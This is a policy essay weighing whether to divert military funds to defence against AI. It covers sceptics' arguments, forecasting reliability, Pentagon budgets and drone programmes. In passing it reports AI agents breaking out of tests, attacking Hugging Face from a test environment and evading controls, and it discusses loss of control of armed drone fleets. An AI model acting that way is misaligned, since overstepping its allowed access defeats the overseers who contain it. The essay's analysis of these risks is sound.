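Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 test runs were near misses, at a rate of about one in 23,500 runs. But that rate depends on a mistake in one contractor's set-up, and companies can change such set-ups in a week. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, a forecaster would also need to know how often such break-ins lead to one. None has so far, which is consistent with a chance of one in a thousand, one in a million or zero.

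## Is the risk too speculative to justify diverting funds?

If the evidence fits a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe about as well as it fits zero, a finance minister might refuse to move any money until someone narrows the estimate. Sceptics give more careful reasons to refuse. Some think the published probabilities have no sound basis, or that AI will spread too slowly to do what people fear. Others object that a large enough imagined loss could justify spending on anything, or would rather deal with the harms and wars that already exist. These arguments don't all count against the same kind of spending.

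### Probabilities without a method

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say that if they told you there was an 80% chance of aliens landing in the next ten years, you would ask for their evidence. They think people have forgotten to do this with AI.

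There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so forecasters use comparisons such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters could instead work from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI, where the danger depends on future inventions and on how governments handle them.

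Estimates of the risk therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The lowest quarter of superforecasters gave estimates that look like zero on the chart. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading one another.

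A good record on other questions can't show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who also knows it but never answers less than 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, the better forecaster would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. The two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by very little, so luck affects their scores far more than the difference in skill.

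That calculation assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both alike, and a rough calculation suggests about 100,000 questions would be enough. About 1,000 would be enough if every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, and a forecasting website could ask that many. So the exaggeration is easier to detect than the essay claims. But a forecaster who passed such a test would have shown skill at predicting rare storms and bankruptcies, which might not carry over to AI.

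The essay also gives reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons to guess low less persuasive, and they set them aside because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

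This makes their argument stronger against bans than against budgets. A government that forbids companies to release open models restricts particular people because of a disputed belief, and should be able to justify that belief to them. Moving $5 billion between defence accounts does not restrict anyone in that way, and governments spend money on disputed judgements every year. Narayanan and Kapoor do think it would be unwise, on this evidence, to increase spending on existential risk many times over. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

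Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, asked whether the uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and he didn't see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk at all. He was happy to choose policies that help if the risk is negligible, provided they also help if it is high.

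Another reader raised an objection that is harder for supporters of spending to answer. To value a programme, a government needs to compare the risk with and without it. This is simple for an asteroid, which will arrive whether or not anyone prepares. But AI companies already make their systems more controllable because customers want that, so it's unclear how large the risk would be without safety work. Jones's model uses the risk if nobody spends anything as its starting point.

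### How slowly AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument comes from a longer essay of April 2025, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard summarises their view as treating AI like electricity, which changed a great deal but was nothing like "a separate species". In his slides of the same title, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. He thinks there is work to do on catastrophic risks but that "we're on track".

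The reasoning is that a new ability has little effect until someone builds a product around it, organisations change how they work, and regulators allow it. A hospital might need years to start using a diagnostic system that already exists. If AI spreads at that pace, society should have time to notice and fix problems, and an emergency transfer of money from the armed forces would be premature.

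But some organisations move faster. By September 2026, the Pentagon had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers, after talks with Anthropic broke down earlier in the year, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Switching suppliers is admittedly easier than adopting AI for the first time.

In their 2026 update for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan use slow adoption to explain why AI won't suddenly destroy jobs, but accept that an attacker needn't wait for any organisation to adopt it. Against misuse, they rely on defenders keeping up. For example, programs that find security flaws at a scale no person could match have been free for years, and defenders benefited from them because they knew their own systems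 better than outsiders did. The adjustment was rough, though, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again.

Slow adoption may make misuse more dangerous. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital needs a budget, a contractor and scheduled downtime before it can fix its computers, and any delay gives the criminal more time to attack them.

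The argument doesn't rule out loss of control either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption would delay a disaster that required AI to run power stations, but not one that began in a developer's own data centre. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It concludes that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

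The two sides are closer on policy than they sound, because Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the best-known sceptics of AI doom, also want more public money for defence against AI. They want governments to invest heavily in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They oppose controls on who may release or use powerful models because they think such controls would delay access by only months. Building a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan don't say how much governments should spend on resilience or suggest taking the money from the armed forces.

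### Tiny chances of enormous losses

An unarmed stranger stops you in the street and asks for your wallet. In return, he promises to use magic powers to save a million lives. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he's telling the truth, so you refuse. He raises his offer to a billion billion lives. If you multiply the lives by the probability, handing over your wallet would now save a million people on average, so you ought to do it. However sceptical you are, he can always promise enough lives to outweigh your doubt.

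Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is enough reason to believe in God. Most people think you should keep the wallet, though they disagree about what is wrong with the reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning behind some people's conviction that AI should be society's top priority. If extinction also means the loss of everyone who might ever live, the reasoning goes, almost any probability of it is enough to justify that priority.

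The result of such a calculation depends almost entirely on the assumed size of the future population. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and there could be a thousand trillion people in the future. The programme saves a million lives on average. At $10 million each, they are worth $10 trillion, nearly ten times what America spends on national defence. If only the 340 million Americans alive today count, the programme is worth $3.4 million. Anyone worried about hostile aliens could also cite a vast future population, and funding every such claim would use up the military budget several times over.

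Jones counts only living Americans in his main calculation, so his argument is not a mugging of this kind. It still needs a modest probability, and how modest depends on whether the money works. Take a programme that costs $2 billion a year for ten years. With lives valued as in his baseline, it breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about eight in a million. If it removes 1% of the danger, the danger has to be at least 0.08% over the decade. The superforecasters' median, spread evenly to 2100, is a little below that, and the experts' is well above it. If the programme removes only 0.1% of the danger, the danger has to be about 0.8%, and even the experts' median is too low. (The 2.4% threshold in the corrected version of Jones's model is higher because that model assumes money achieves much less.)

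A sceptic can accept cost-benefit analysis and still oppose the funding because she doubts the danger or the programme. But it would be unfair to treat every low-probability danger as a Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money on the strength of a claim nobody can check. Testers can check whether AI agents evade controls and whether a new safeguard stops them.

### Present harms and present wars

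Natasha Lennard (2026) has a different complaint, arguing in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between an AI apocalypse and AI redemption leads people to overlook data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get very rich.

Two weeks later the same website published an example in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). Biddle, citing CNN, writes that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model in the spring to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle thinks the incident could have led to human extinction. A person was supervising the model, and it had no goals of its own.

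Errors like this are hard to avoid when a system searches for something rare. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, makes this point about military image analysis. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system checks 100,000 images a day, ten of which show a real threat, and classifies 99% of images correctly. It will probably catch all ten threats, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about 99% of its warnings will be wrong.

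Checking such systems before they mislead anyone is defence against AI in the sense used here. Because much of the work is secret, the armed forces would have to allow these checks and might well pay for them. If the Pentagon bought a little less AI and tested it more, it would be reallocating military money, and people could support that without believing in superintelligence. The complaint about distraction therefore supports this one small transfer.

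Current wars are a better reason to leave the money where it is. Soldiers and civilians are dying in Ukraine now, and we don't need a forecast to know that air defences save lives. But this is an objection to taking money from forces that need it, not to providing new money for defence against AI. Governments also can't always put present harms first, because some protections, such as flood walls, have to be built before the danger arrives.

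### The official dismissals

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put the sceptical case more bluntly in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just left his job as a researcher at Anthropic, warning publicly that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On 10 September, Michael told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of predictions about mass unemployment and the end of humanity. He attributed the reaction to fear of data centres and change. According to Claims Journal, he thinks the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with the government could reduce the potential harms.

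Michael's explanation of why people are afraid doesn't show that they are wrong. He relies on markets to punish a company whose product fails its customers, but most victims of a catastrophe would never have been customers, and the company can't lose more than it is worth. He also has a stake in the matter. He leads the Pentagon's drive to adopt AI faster, and he helped lead its negotiations with Anthropic, which the Pentagon declared a supply-chain risk after the company asked for extra safeguards on military use.

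Four days later President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax, comparing it with global warming and the investigation into his links with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argued that everyone had "seen this movie before", with alarmed media and predictions that we'd all be dead in ten years, as Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports. Past failed predictions are a good reason to distrust new ones, but they can't show that the danger is zero, because if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it.

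Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would ruin them, and took AI executives' calls for it as a sign that something was wrong. People usually find a warning more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. It's unclear whether AI executives' warnings do, because strict rules may hurt their smaller rivals more and a frightening product sounds powerful. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* points out that Trump himself has bought millions of dollars of shares in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

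Other parts of the government were less dismissive. On the day of Michael's speech, The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, was working with members of both parties to draft a bill on catastrophic AI risks. In early October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its charter lists Michael as a vice chair, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

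RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the force used its first meeting to ask the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes as aimed partly at misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals. The administration mocks the fear of extinction, but it is preparing for misuse and has ordered a study of control. These positions are consistent if officials think loss of control is unlikely but worth studying, though not if they call the whole subject a hoax.

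### What nuclear planners know

Supporters of spending on defence against AI point out that defence ministries have never needed to know how often a threat occurs before paying to counter it. Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so there is no record from which to estimate how often one occurs, but governments still spend heavily every year to deter one. If an unknown frequency justified spending nothing, governments would have to stop funding the nuclear deterrent too.

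This is a good answer to anyone who demands statistics before spending anything, but nuclear planners know much more about their threat than AI planners do. They know what the weapons do, from two destroyed cities and about 2,000 test explosions. They know who has them and roughly how many, and they have studied for decades how a crisis might escalate, though they can't estimate how likely a leader is to order an attack. Nobody can describe in any detail how losing control of today's AI systems would lead to mass death, and the adversary doesn't exist yet. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence before spending as much on loss of control as on the nuclear threat.

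The other AI dangers are closer to the nuclear case. Planners who worry about a rival state's AI can name the state, and those who worry about AI-assisted hacking know which networks are weak and what attackers have done before. A defence ministry could fund protection against these dangers under its usual standards of evidence.

Jagannathan (2026), in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, argues that unchecked AI is a greater threat than nuclear weapons because countries have not used nuclear weapons since 1945 and are unlikely to do so unless their survival is at stake. But eight decades without nuclear war could reflect luck, or the money that governments spent on deterrence. And much of what he fears from AI is lost jobs, fraud and a stock market crash, which are serious but odd to rank against nuclear war.

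### Exaggerated threats

Defence budgets have a long history of exaggerated dangers. In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and by the end of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. In 2003 America invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that inspectors never found. Sceptics can fairly say that AI companies now have motives to exaggerate the danger, as arms makers and generals did, and that a large budget for defence against AI would strengthen those motives, because the companies would hope to sell the defences.

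Governments have also underestimated threats. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than Western intelligence had believed. The record shows that officials judge hidden threats badly, but not that they always overestimate them.

If generals overstate conventional threats, the last billion they receive does less good than they claim, so moving it elsewhere sacrifices less protection. Even if the threat from AI is exaggerated to the same degree, the case for reallocation still holds. In the earlier example, the last military dollar prevents 50 cents of loss and a dollar for AI prevents 80. If both figures are twice as high as they should be, the true values are 25 and 40 cents, and AI is still the better use of a military dollar. The case for new money is weaker, however, because a dollar has to prevent at least a dollar of loss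 to be worth taking from taxpayers, and 40 cents falls further short of that than 80.

Nobody has tested forecasts of AI catastrophe against events, so they could be too high by a factor of a hundred while the military's figures are too high by only a factor of two. In that case, diverting the funds would be a mistake.

### Unquantified or improbable?

Much of the argument about AI confuses improbable events with events whose probability is unknown. Winning a national lottery is improbable, and anyone can work out the odds. Nobody can give a figure for the chance that an untested drug will poison people, but no regulator would take that as proof that the drug is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor's main criticism, if correct, shows that the probability of harm from AI is unknown. It doesn't show that the harm is improbable, as Johnson needs it to be.

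Three law professors, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), draw the same distinction in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They write that most experts who warn of extinction claim only that the risk is unclear and so can't be ignored, not that extinction is likely. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a government shouldn't put off preventing serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. In their view, the right to life in international law already obliges states to act. They acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about exactly what the principle requires. The duty they derive is to regulate AI, and it doesn't specify how much a government should spend or from which budget.

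Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, has spent years criticising the precautionary principle. He objects that doing something and doing nothing both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks would forbid both. He also thinks regulators usually do harm when they choose the option with the least bad worst case. But he accepts that that approach can make sense when the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, as long as prevention doesn't cost too much or give up very large benefits.

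A big transfer from the armed forces fits that exception poorly. Neglecting defence against AI may at worst lead to extinction, but weakening the armed forces could lead to defeat in a major war, perhaps a nuclear one. Since neither risk has been quantified, caution isn't a reason to put one ahead of the other. It is a better argument for new money, where the worst outcome is usually wasted taxes, or for a transfer too small to plausibly cause a defeat.

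### Paying to find out first

Before deciding whether to fund a huge programme, a government can pay for better information about the risk. This is especially valuable when estimates are far apart. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The average is about 1%, but the true risk is either far lower or far higher, so a budget designed for 1% would be either too large or too small.

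Suppose also that a $100 billion programme would prevent $600 billion of expected loss if the risk is high and almost nothing if it is low. With a 10% chance that the risk is high, the expected benefit is about $60 billion, which is less than the programme's cost, so a government that has to decide today should not fund it. But if a $2 billion study could show whether the risk is high, the government could run the programme only if it is. On average it would gain $50 billion from the programme, or $48 billion after paying for the study.

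Any study can be wrong. If this one missed a real danger one time in five and raised a false alarm one time in ten, the average gain would fall to $29 billion. Waiting for the results could reduce the gain even more, to $5 billion if the delay halved the good the programme could do. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, so staged spending works only if the early research finishes soon enough to leave time for the rest.

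The American military began funding atomic bomb research when the bomb was still a speculative idea. Early in 1940 the army and navy transferred $6,000 to buy materials for uranium experiments. Large sums followed only after research had persuaded officials that a bomb would work. The money was for a weapon rather than a defence. The German bomb that the scientists feared turned out to be nowhere near completion, but nobody could have known that in 1940.

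Requiring companies to report their accidents would be one of the cheapest ways to learn about AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton said in October that his task force was considering this, after Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests. A full record of near misses would begin to fill the gap that Narayanan and Kapoor complain about, because forecasters could count how often small failures turn into larger ones, though they still couldn't use it to work out the frequency of extinction.

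The science advisers' study is another early expense. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, leads the council that will run it, and Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that it will draw on experts including Nobel laureates. The force has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027. Josh Gottheimer, one of the Democrats behind the bill on AI agents, has questioned whether it will produce real protection or just good publicity, according to Hindustan Times. The study is hard to trust because the president who will receive it has already called the main danger a hoax. Congress could guard against this by deciding in advance which findings would release more money and which would end the programme, and by having outsiders run the tests.

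A first stage of $2 billion would be about 0.2% of American spending on national defence, so the government could fund it with new money or from the Pentagon's budget without much loss to taxpayers or the armed forces. Relabelling existing tests as defence would cost nothing, but the government wouldn't learn anything new from it.

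## What would conventional defence lose, and must the money come from there?

A $2 billion study would barely affect the Pentagon's budget. But if it found a serious danger, supporters of defence against AI would ask for much more money, and generals and admirals would have to choose what to give up.

### The price in missiles, submarines and pay

The table converts four transfers into things the armed forces buy. The middle two are shares of the $1,009 billion the Pentagon has for 2026, according to the Department of War's *Overview* (2026). The largest is Jones's 1% of GDP.

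| Transfer | Interceptors | Submarines | Training, operations and maintenance | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 75 THAAD or 230 Patriot | An eighth of one | 3 days | A sixth of the 2027 pay rise |
| $10 billion (1% of the budget) | 760 THAAD or 2,300 Patriot | 1.3 | 4 weeks | 1.7 times the pay rise |
| $101 billion (10% of the budget) | 7,600 THAAD or 23,000 Patriot | 13 | 9 months | Half a year's personnel costs |
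| $320 billion (1% of GDP) | 24,000 THAAD or 73,000 Patriot | 43 | 2 years and 5 months | 19 months' personnel costs |

THAAD and Patriot interceptors both shoot down ballistic missiles, but THAAD does so at greater heights. In its annual book of weapon costs, the Department of Defense (2026) plans to buy 857 THAAD interceptors in 2027 for $11.4 billion, or $13.3 million each, and 3,203 of the newest Patriot interceptors for $14 billion, or $4.4 million each. Two Virginia-class attack submarines account for $15 billion, but that sum also pays for parts of later boats and work on the shipyards, so the table overstates the price of a submarine. The last two columns use the $131.1 billion request for core readiness, the $5.8 billion that a pay rise would cost in 2027, and the $205.1 billion request for personnel.

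A billion dollars is 0.1% of the budget, but it can be the entire funding of a small programme. In 2026 the Pentagon bought 55 THAAD interceptors for $823 million, so taking a billion from that account would have cancelled the whole year's purchase. Taking it from the $224 billion budgeted that year for all weapons and equipment would have cut the total by less than half of 1%.

Weapon counts are less useful for comparison at the two larger scales, because no factory could build 7,600 THAAD interceptors in a year. The $101 billion is 45% of what the Pentagon is spending on weapons and equipment in 2026. The $320 billion is more than that entire amount, so taking it from the existing budget would mean taking some of it from soldiers' pay, training or research.

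### What the armed forces are short of

Missiles are the most urgent need. In April, WRTV's *Pentagon’s 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict* (2026) reported that the war with Iran was using up American missile stocks faster than any other war in recent history. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), $4.8 billion of the THAAD money is for 373 interceptors, partly to replace those American forces fired in the previous year.

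The full shortage is probably worse, because Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that his staff had drawn up the budget before the war began. KSL's *Trump's $1.5 trillion defense budget includes $750 billion for ships, jets* reports that the budget has no money for the war, and that a senior official expected to request it separately. The White House sent Congress that request, for $67 billion, in June. The Congressional Research Service says officials had warned that the two might overlap, so it isn't safe to add them together.

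The interceptors are also among the purchases that Congress is least certain to fund. All but 27 THAAD and 267 Patriot interceptors depend on the $350 billion of mandatory money, which needs its own law. In early September, the House's defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee's version covered only those 27 and 267. But the Senate's appropriators have since moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into their annual bill, and some of that may pay for missiles. Anyone who wants to redirect the mandatory money should therefore say whether the interceptors would be cut.

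Ukraine needs many of the same weapons. Patriot batteries are its main protection against Russian ballistic missiles, so it competes with American forces in the Middle East for interceptors. The Department of War acknowledges that recent wars have exposed how much more air defences cost than the cheap drones and missiles they stop. An army that fires $4.4 million interceptors at cheap drones can run out of interceptors even if it shoots down every drone.

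In the Pacific, American planners want China's leaders to believe that an invasion of Taiwan would fail. The 2027 request includes $11.7 billion for the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, which pays for exercises, missile defences and bases in the region. Another $2 billion is for Taiwan, half to strengthen the island's defences and half to replace American weapons already sent there. The 1% transfer is nearly as large as the initiative's whole budget, although that budget excludes forces that could fight anywhere, such as submarines.

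A transfer would also make NATO's spending targets harder to meet. America spends 3.17% of GDP, about $107 billion a year short of the 3.5% that the allies have promised to spend on core defence by 2035. Britain, at 2.56%, is about $40 billion short. A 10% transfer would roughly double the American gap while Washington is pressing allies around the world to spend 5%. The harm would be more diplomatic than military, since missing an agreed spending level doesn't show how much defence the last dollar would have provided.

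### How a cut could start a war

Suppose a government would gain 100 by seizing an island and lose 300 if the attempt failed. If its chance of success is *p*, attacking pays only when

*p* × 100 > (1 − *p*) × 300

which means when *p* is above 75%. If a cut to the defender's forces raises the attacker's chance from 50% to 55%, nothing happens, and the defender has saved some money. If the same cut raises it from 72% to 77%, there is a war. The last billion spent on deterrence is therefore worth either very little or a great deal, and generals can't be sure which, because the answer depends on what a few people in Beijing or Moscow privately believe.

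If one country made cuts alone, a potential attacker's forces wouldn't shrink too, as they would under the joint cut that Smerlak and Rovelli proposed. The cuts would also be public, so a rival might take them as a sign of weakening resolve, and allies who had relied on America might decide to build their own nuclear weapons.

Some cuts don't carry this risk. Giving up a leased warehouse in Virginia, for example, would not make Taiwan easier to invade. Some American purchases may also do little except lead China to buy more, in which case giving them up would reduce security less than it seems.

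A war between great powers could also make AI more dangerous. Each side would rush AI into its weapons and command systems and be less willing to wait for tests. They would stop telling each other about accidents, and any agreement to restrain AI development would probably collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord calls great-power war an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes other catastrophes more likely even if it wouldn't end humanity by itself. But a war over Taiwan could wreck the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips, which might slow AI for years.

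A transfer could cancel out its own benefit by making war more likely. Suppose that moving $100 billion a year to defence against AI lowers the chance of extinction from AI by 0.05 percentage points over a decade, but makes a great-power war one percentage point more likely. If such a war would add five points to the risk from AI, the transfer also raises that risk by 1% of five points, or 0.05 points. Humanity is then no safer from AI, and this doesn't count the people the war itself would kill. If the war would add only one point, four-fifths of the benefit remains. These numbers are invented, but anyone who proposes a 10% transfer is relying on some estimate of each.

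### What the last defence dollar buys

The Pentagon itself thinks some of its spending achieves little. In its 2027 budget, it claims $19.4 billion of new savings, nearly 2% of its 2026 funding. Of this, $13.3 billion comes from using fewer contractors and $2.5 billion from dropping failing or outdated programmes, such as the Constellation frigate. The year before, it claimed nearly $30 billion. Departments tend to describe ordinary cuts as efficiencies, and the Pentagon plans to spend the savings on weapons. But if even half of this year's claimed savings are real, about 1% of the budget was buying very little.

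Members of Congress disagree with the Pentagon about what to cut. The Senate Armed Services Committee would take $1 billion from the Navy's new battleship because it thinks the Navy has asked for the money too early. The Pentagon wants to stop buying the E-7 Wedgetail, a radar plane, but that committee and House appropriators want to buy it anyway.

Other items have little to do with foreign armies. The 2027 request includes $605 million to keep the National Guard on the streets of Washington, DC, and $870 million for school vouchers for the children of service members. Those two items would cover the $1 billion transfer with $475 million left over.

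Critics also point out that the Pentagon failed every full audit from its first, in 2018, to the one for 2025. Auditors couldn't find enough evidence to judge whether its accounts were right. This doesn't prove waste, since equipment can work even when its records are missing. But a department that can't list its spare parts will sometimes buy parts it already has, and it will struggle to show what its spending achieved. The Pentagon has asked for $1.7 billion for audit work and aims to pass by the end of 2028. Until it passes, the failed audits are also a reason for caution about any AI programme inside the Pentagon, because the same bookkeepers would handle that programme's accounts.

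The least painful money to redirect is money that the armed forces don't have yet. The White House wants to give the Pentagon $440.9 billion more in 2027 than in 2026. The $101 billion transfer is less than a quarter of that, and even 1% of GDP would leave the Pentagon with $121 billion more than it has now. (Strictly, this would be new money for AI rather than reallocation.)

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White House Unveils $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget. What Comes Next?*, the defence budget analyst Todd Harrison doubts that the Pentagon can spend so much so quickly, and notes that the White House projects only $1.284 trillion for 2028. The Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* quotes Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, on the request: "The president thought of the highest number he could fathom and then tweeted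 it." It also reports that the panel's Republican chairman, Mitch McConnell, is sceptical of using a separate law for the mandatory part.

The Pentagon says the timing of the mandatory spending is meant to be flexible. Hurst described the money as a one-time boost that officials could commit over a longer period, so the armed forces might still need whatever is left unspent in 2027.

But much of the increase may never arrive. If Congress passes only the Senate appropriators' $1.072 trillion bill, the Pentagon will have about $63 billion more than in 2026. Military construction, which Congress funds in a separate bill, would add somewhat to that. The increase would easily cover a 1% transfer, but a 10% transfer would leave the armed forces with less than they have today, while they are replacing the missiles they fired at Iran.

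### The $54.6 billion drone request

Part of the proposed increase would buy AI. The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2025 to speed up the mass production of drones and other uncrewed machines. Breaking Defense (2026) says it replaced Replicator, an earlier drone initiative. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the group's funding would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

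The official documents confirm the figure only as a request. The Congressional Research Service lists $53.6 billion of mandatory funding and $1 billion of ordinary annual funding, so 98% of the total depends on the separate law. In early September, the three main bills in Congress contained only the $1 billion. The Senate Armed Services Committee would also withhold some of the group's funds and part of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon delivers reports that Congress has already demanded.

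The increase is also smaller than it looks, because some of the money is for work that other offices used to do. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion brings together "all unmanned efforts" for the first time. But the Department of War lists about $15 billion more for autonomous and remotely operated systems elsewhere in the budget, and about $6 billion more for defences against drones.

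The Department of War divides the $53.6 billion as follows.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones at more than 250 sites | 14.4 |
| A supply network for autonomous systems | 13.5 |
| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 |
| Staff, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 |

The $14.4 billion for defences would protect against AI when enemy drones use it, but it would go to sites that matter to the armed forces and wouldn't cover most towns. The rest buys AI for military use, which could still help against a rival state. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, told DefenseScoop (2026) that to protect its own forces, America had to learn from how Ukrainians fight drones with drones.

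The $4.5 billion for software could add to the danger. Part of it would develop what the Pentagon calls intent-based tasking, which presumably means that a commander sets an aim and the machines work out how to achieve it. That is useful when an enemy is jamming the radio, but it is also what people who fear loss of control would least like to see in a weapon. None of these drones is anything like a superintelligence. But sceptics often ask how a misbehaving program could kill anyone, and it could do so through a large armed fleet running shared software. A hacker who took over the software could use the fleet in the same way.

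None of the five items is specifically for ensuring that operators can stop the machines, although some of the software money pays for testing and many details are secret. Two per cent of the group's request would provide $1.1 billion for such work, about half of what the world is on course to spend on AI safety in 2026. Generals also have reason to want this work, because they need drones that follow orders.

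### Other claims on the same money

If the armed forces can spare some money, pandemic preparation has a strong claim on it, partly because planners have a record of past pandemics to work from and no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed about $10 billion a year more from abroad to prepare for the next pandemic, almost exactly the size of the 1% transfer. Pandemic preparation also limits the harm from misuse of AI, so the two purposes partly overlap. The Pentagon already does some of this work, and its 2027 budget request would expand the computing power it uses for biodefence.

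Climate adaptation could absorb the largest transfer in the table. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that developing countries will need $310–365 billion a year for it by 2035. They received about $26 billion from abroad for this in 2023. Engineers know how to build sea walls, so there is much less doubt that the money would work than there is with alignment research. But most of the benefit would go to people outside America, so Congress would be hard to persuade.

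One option is to borrow less. The US government pays around $1 trillion a year in interest, about as much as it spends on its armed forces. At an average rate of 3.4%, reducing the debt by $100 billion would save about $3.4 billion every year, almost without risk. A government that spends the $100 billion on defence against AI instead has to believe that the protection is worth more than those savings.

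### Other ways to pay

In the earlier example, defence against AI was a better use of the last military dollar than weapons, but leaving the dollar with taxpayers was better still. A more effective programme would be worth raising taxes for. So the money has to come from the military budget only if politics fixes the size of that budget, and Congress will move money within it but won't cut it or raise taxes. Congress may well behave this way, but that would be a political reason for using the military budget, unrelated to AI itself.

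General taxation could easily cover the smaller sums. A billion dollars a year is about $3 per American, and $10 billion is about $30. The larger sums come to roughly $300 and $940 per person a year, which voters would notice. Taxes also discourage some work and investment, so raising a dollar costs the economy more than a dollar. If it costs $1.25, a programme that prevents $1.50 of loss per dollar spent is still worth funding, but one that prevents $1.10 is not.

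A tax on AI chips, the one source of funds that Jones mentions, would put the cost on the industry that creates the danger. A 5% tax on $200 billion of chip sales would raise $10 billion if sales did not fall. If the tax reduced sales, it would raise less but also slow the growth of the most powerful systems, which some of its supporters would count as a success. The main weakness is that companies could build their data centres in countries without the tax. The US government could limit this by also taxing American chip designers' sales abroad, but that might help their Chinese competitors.

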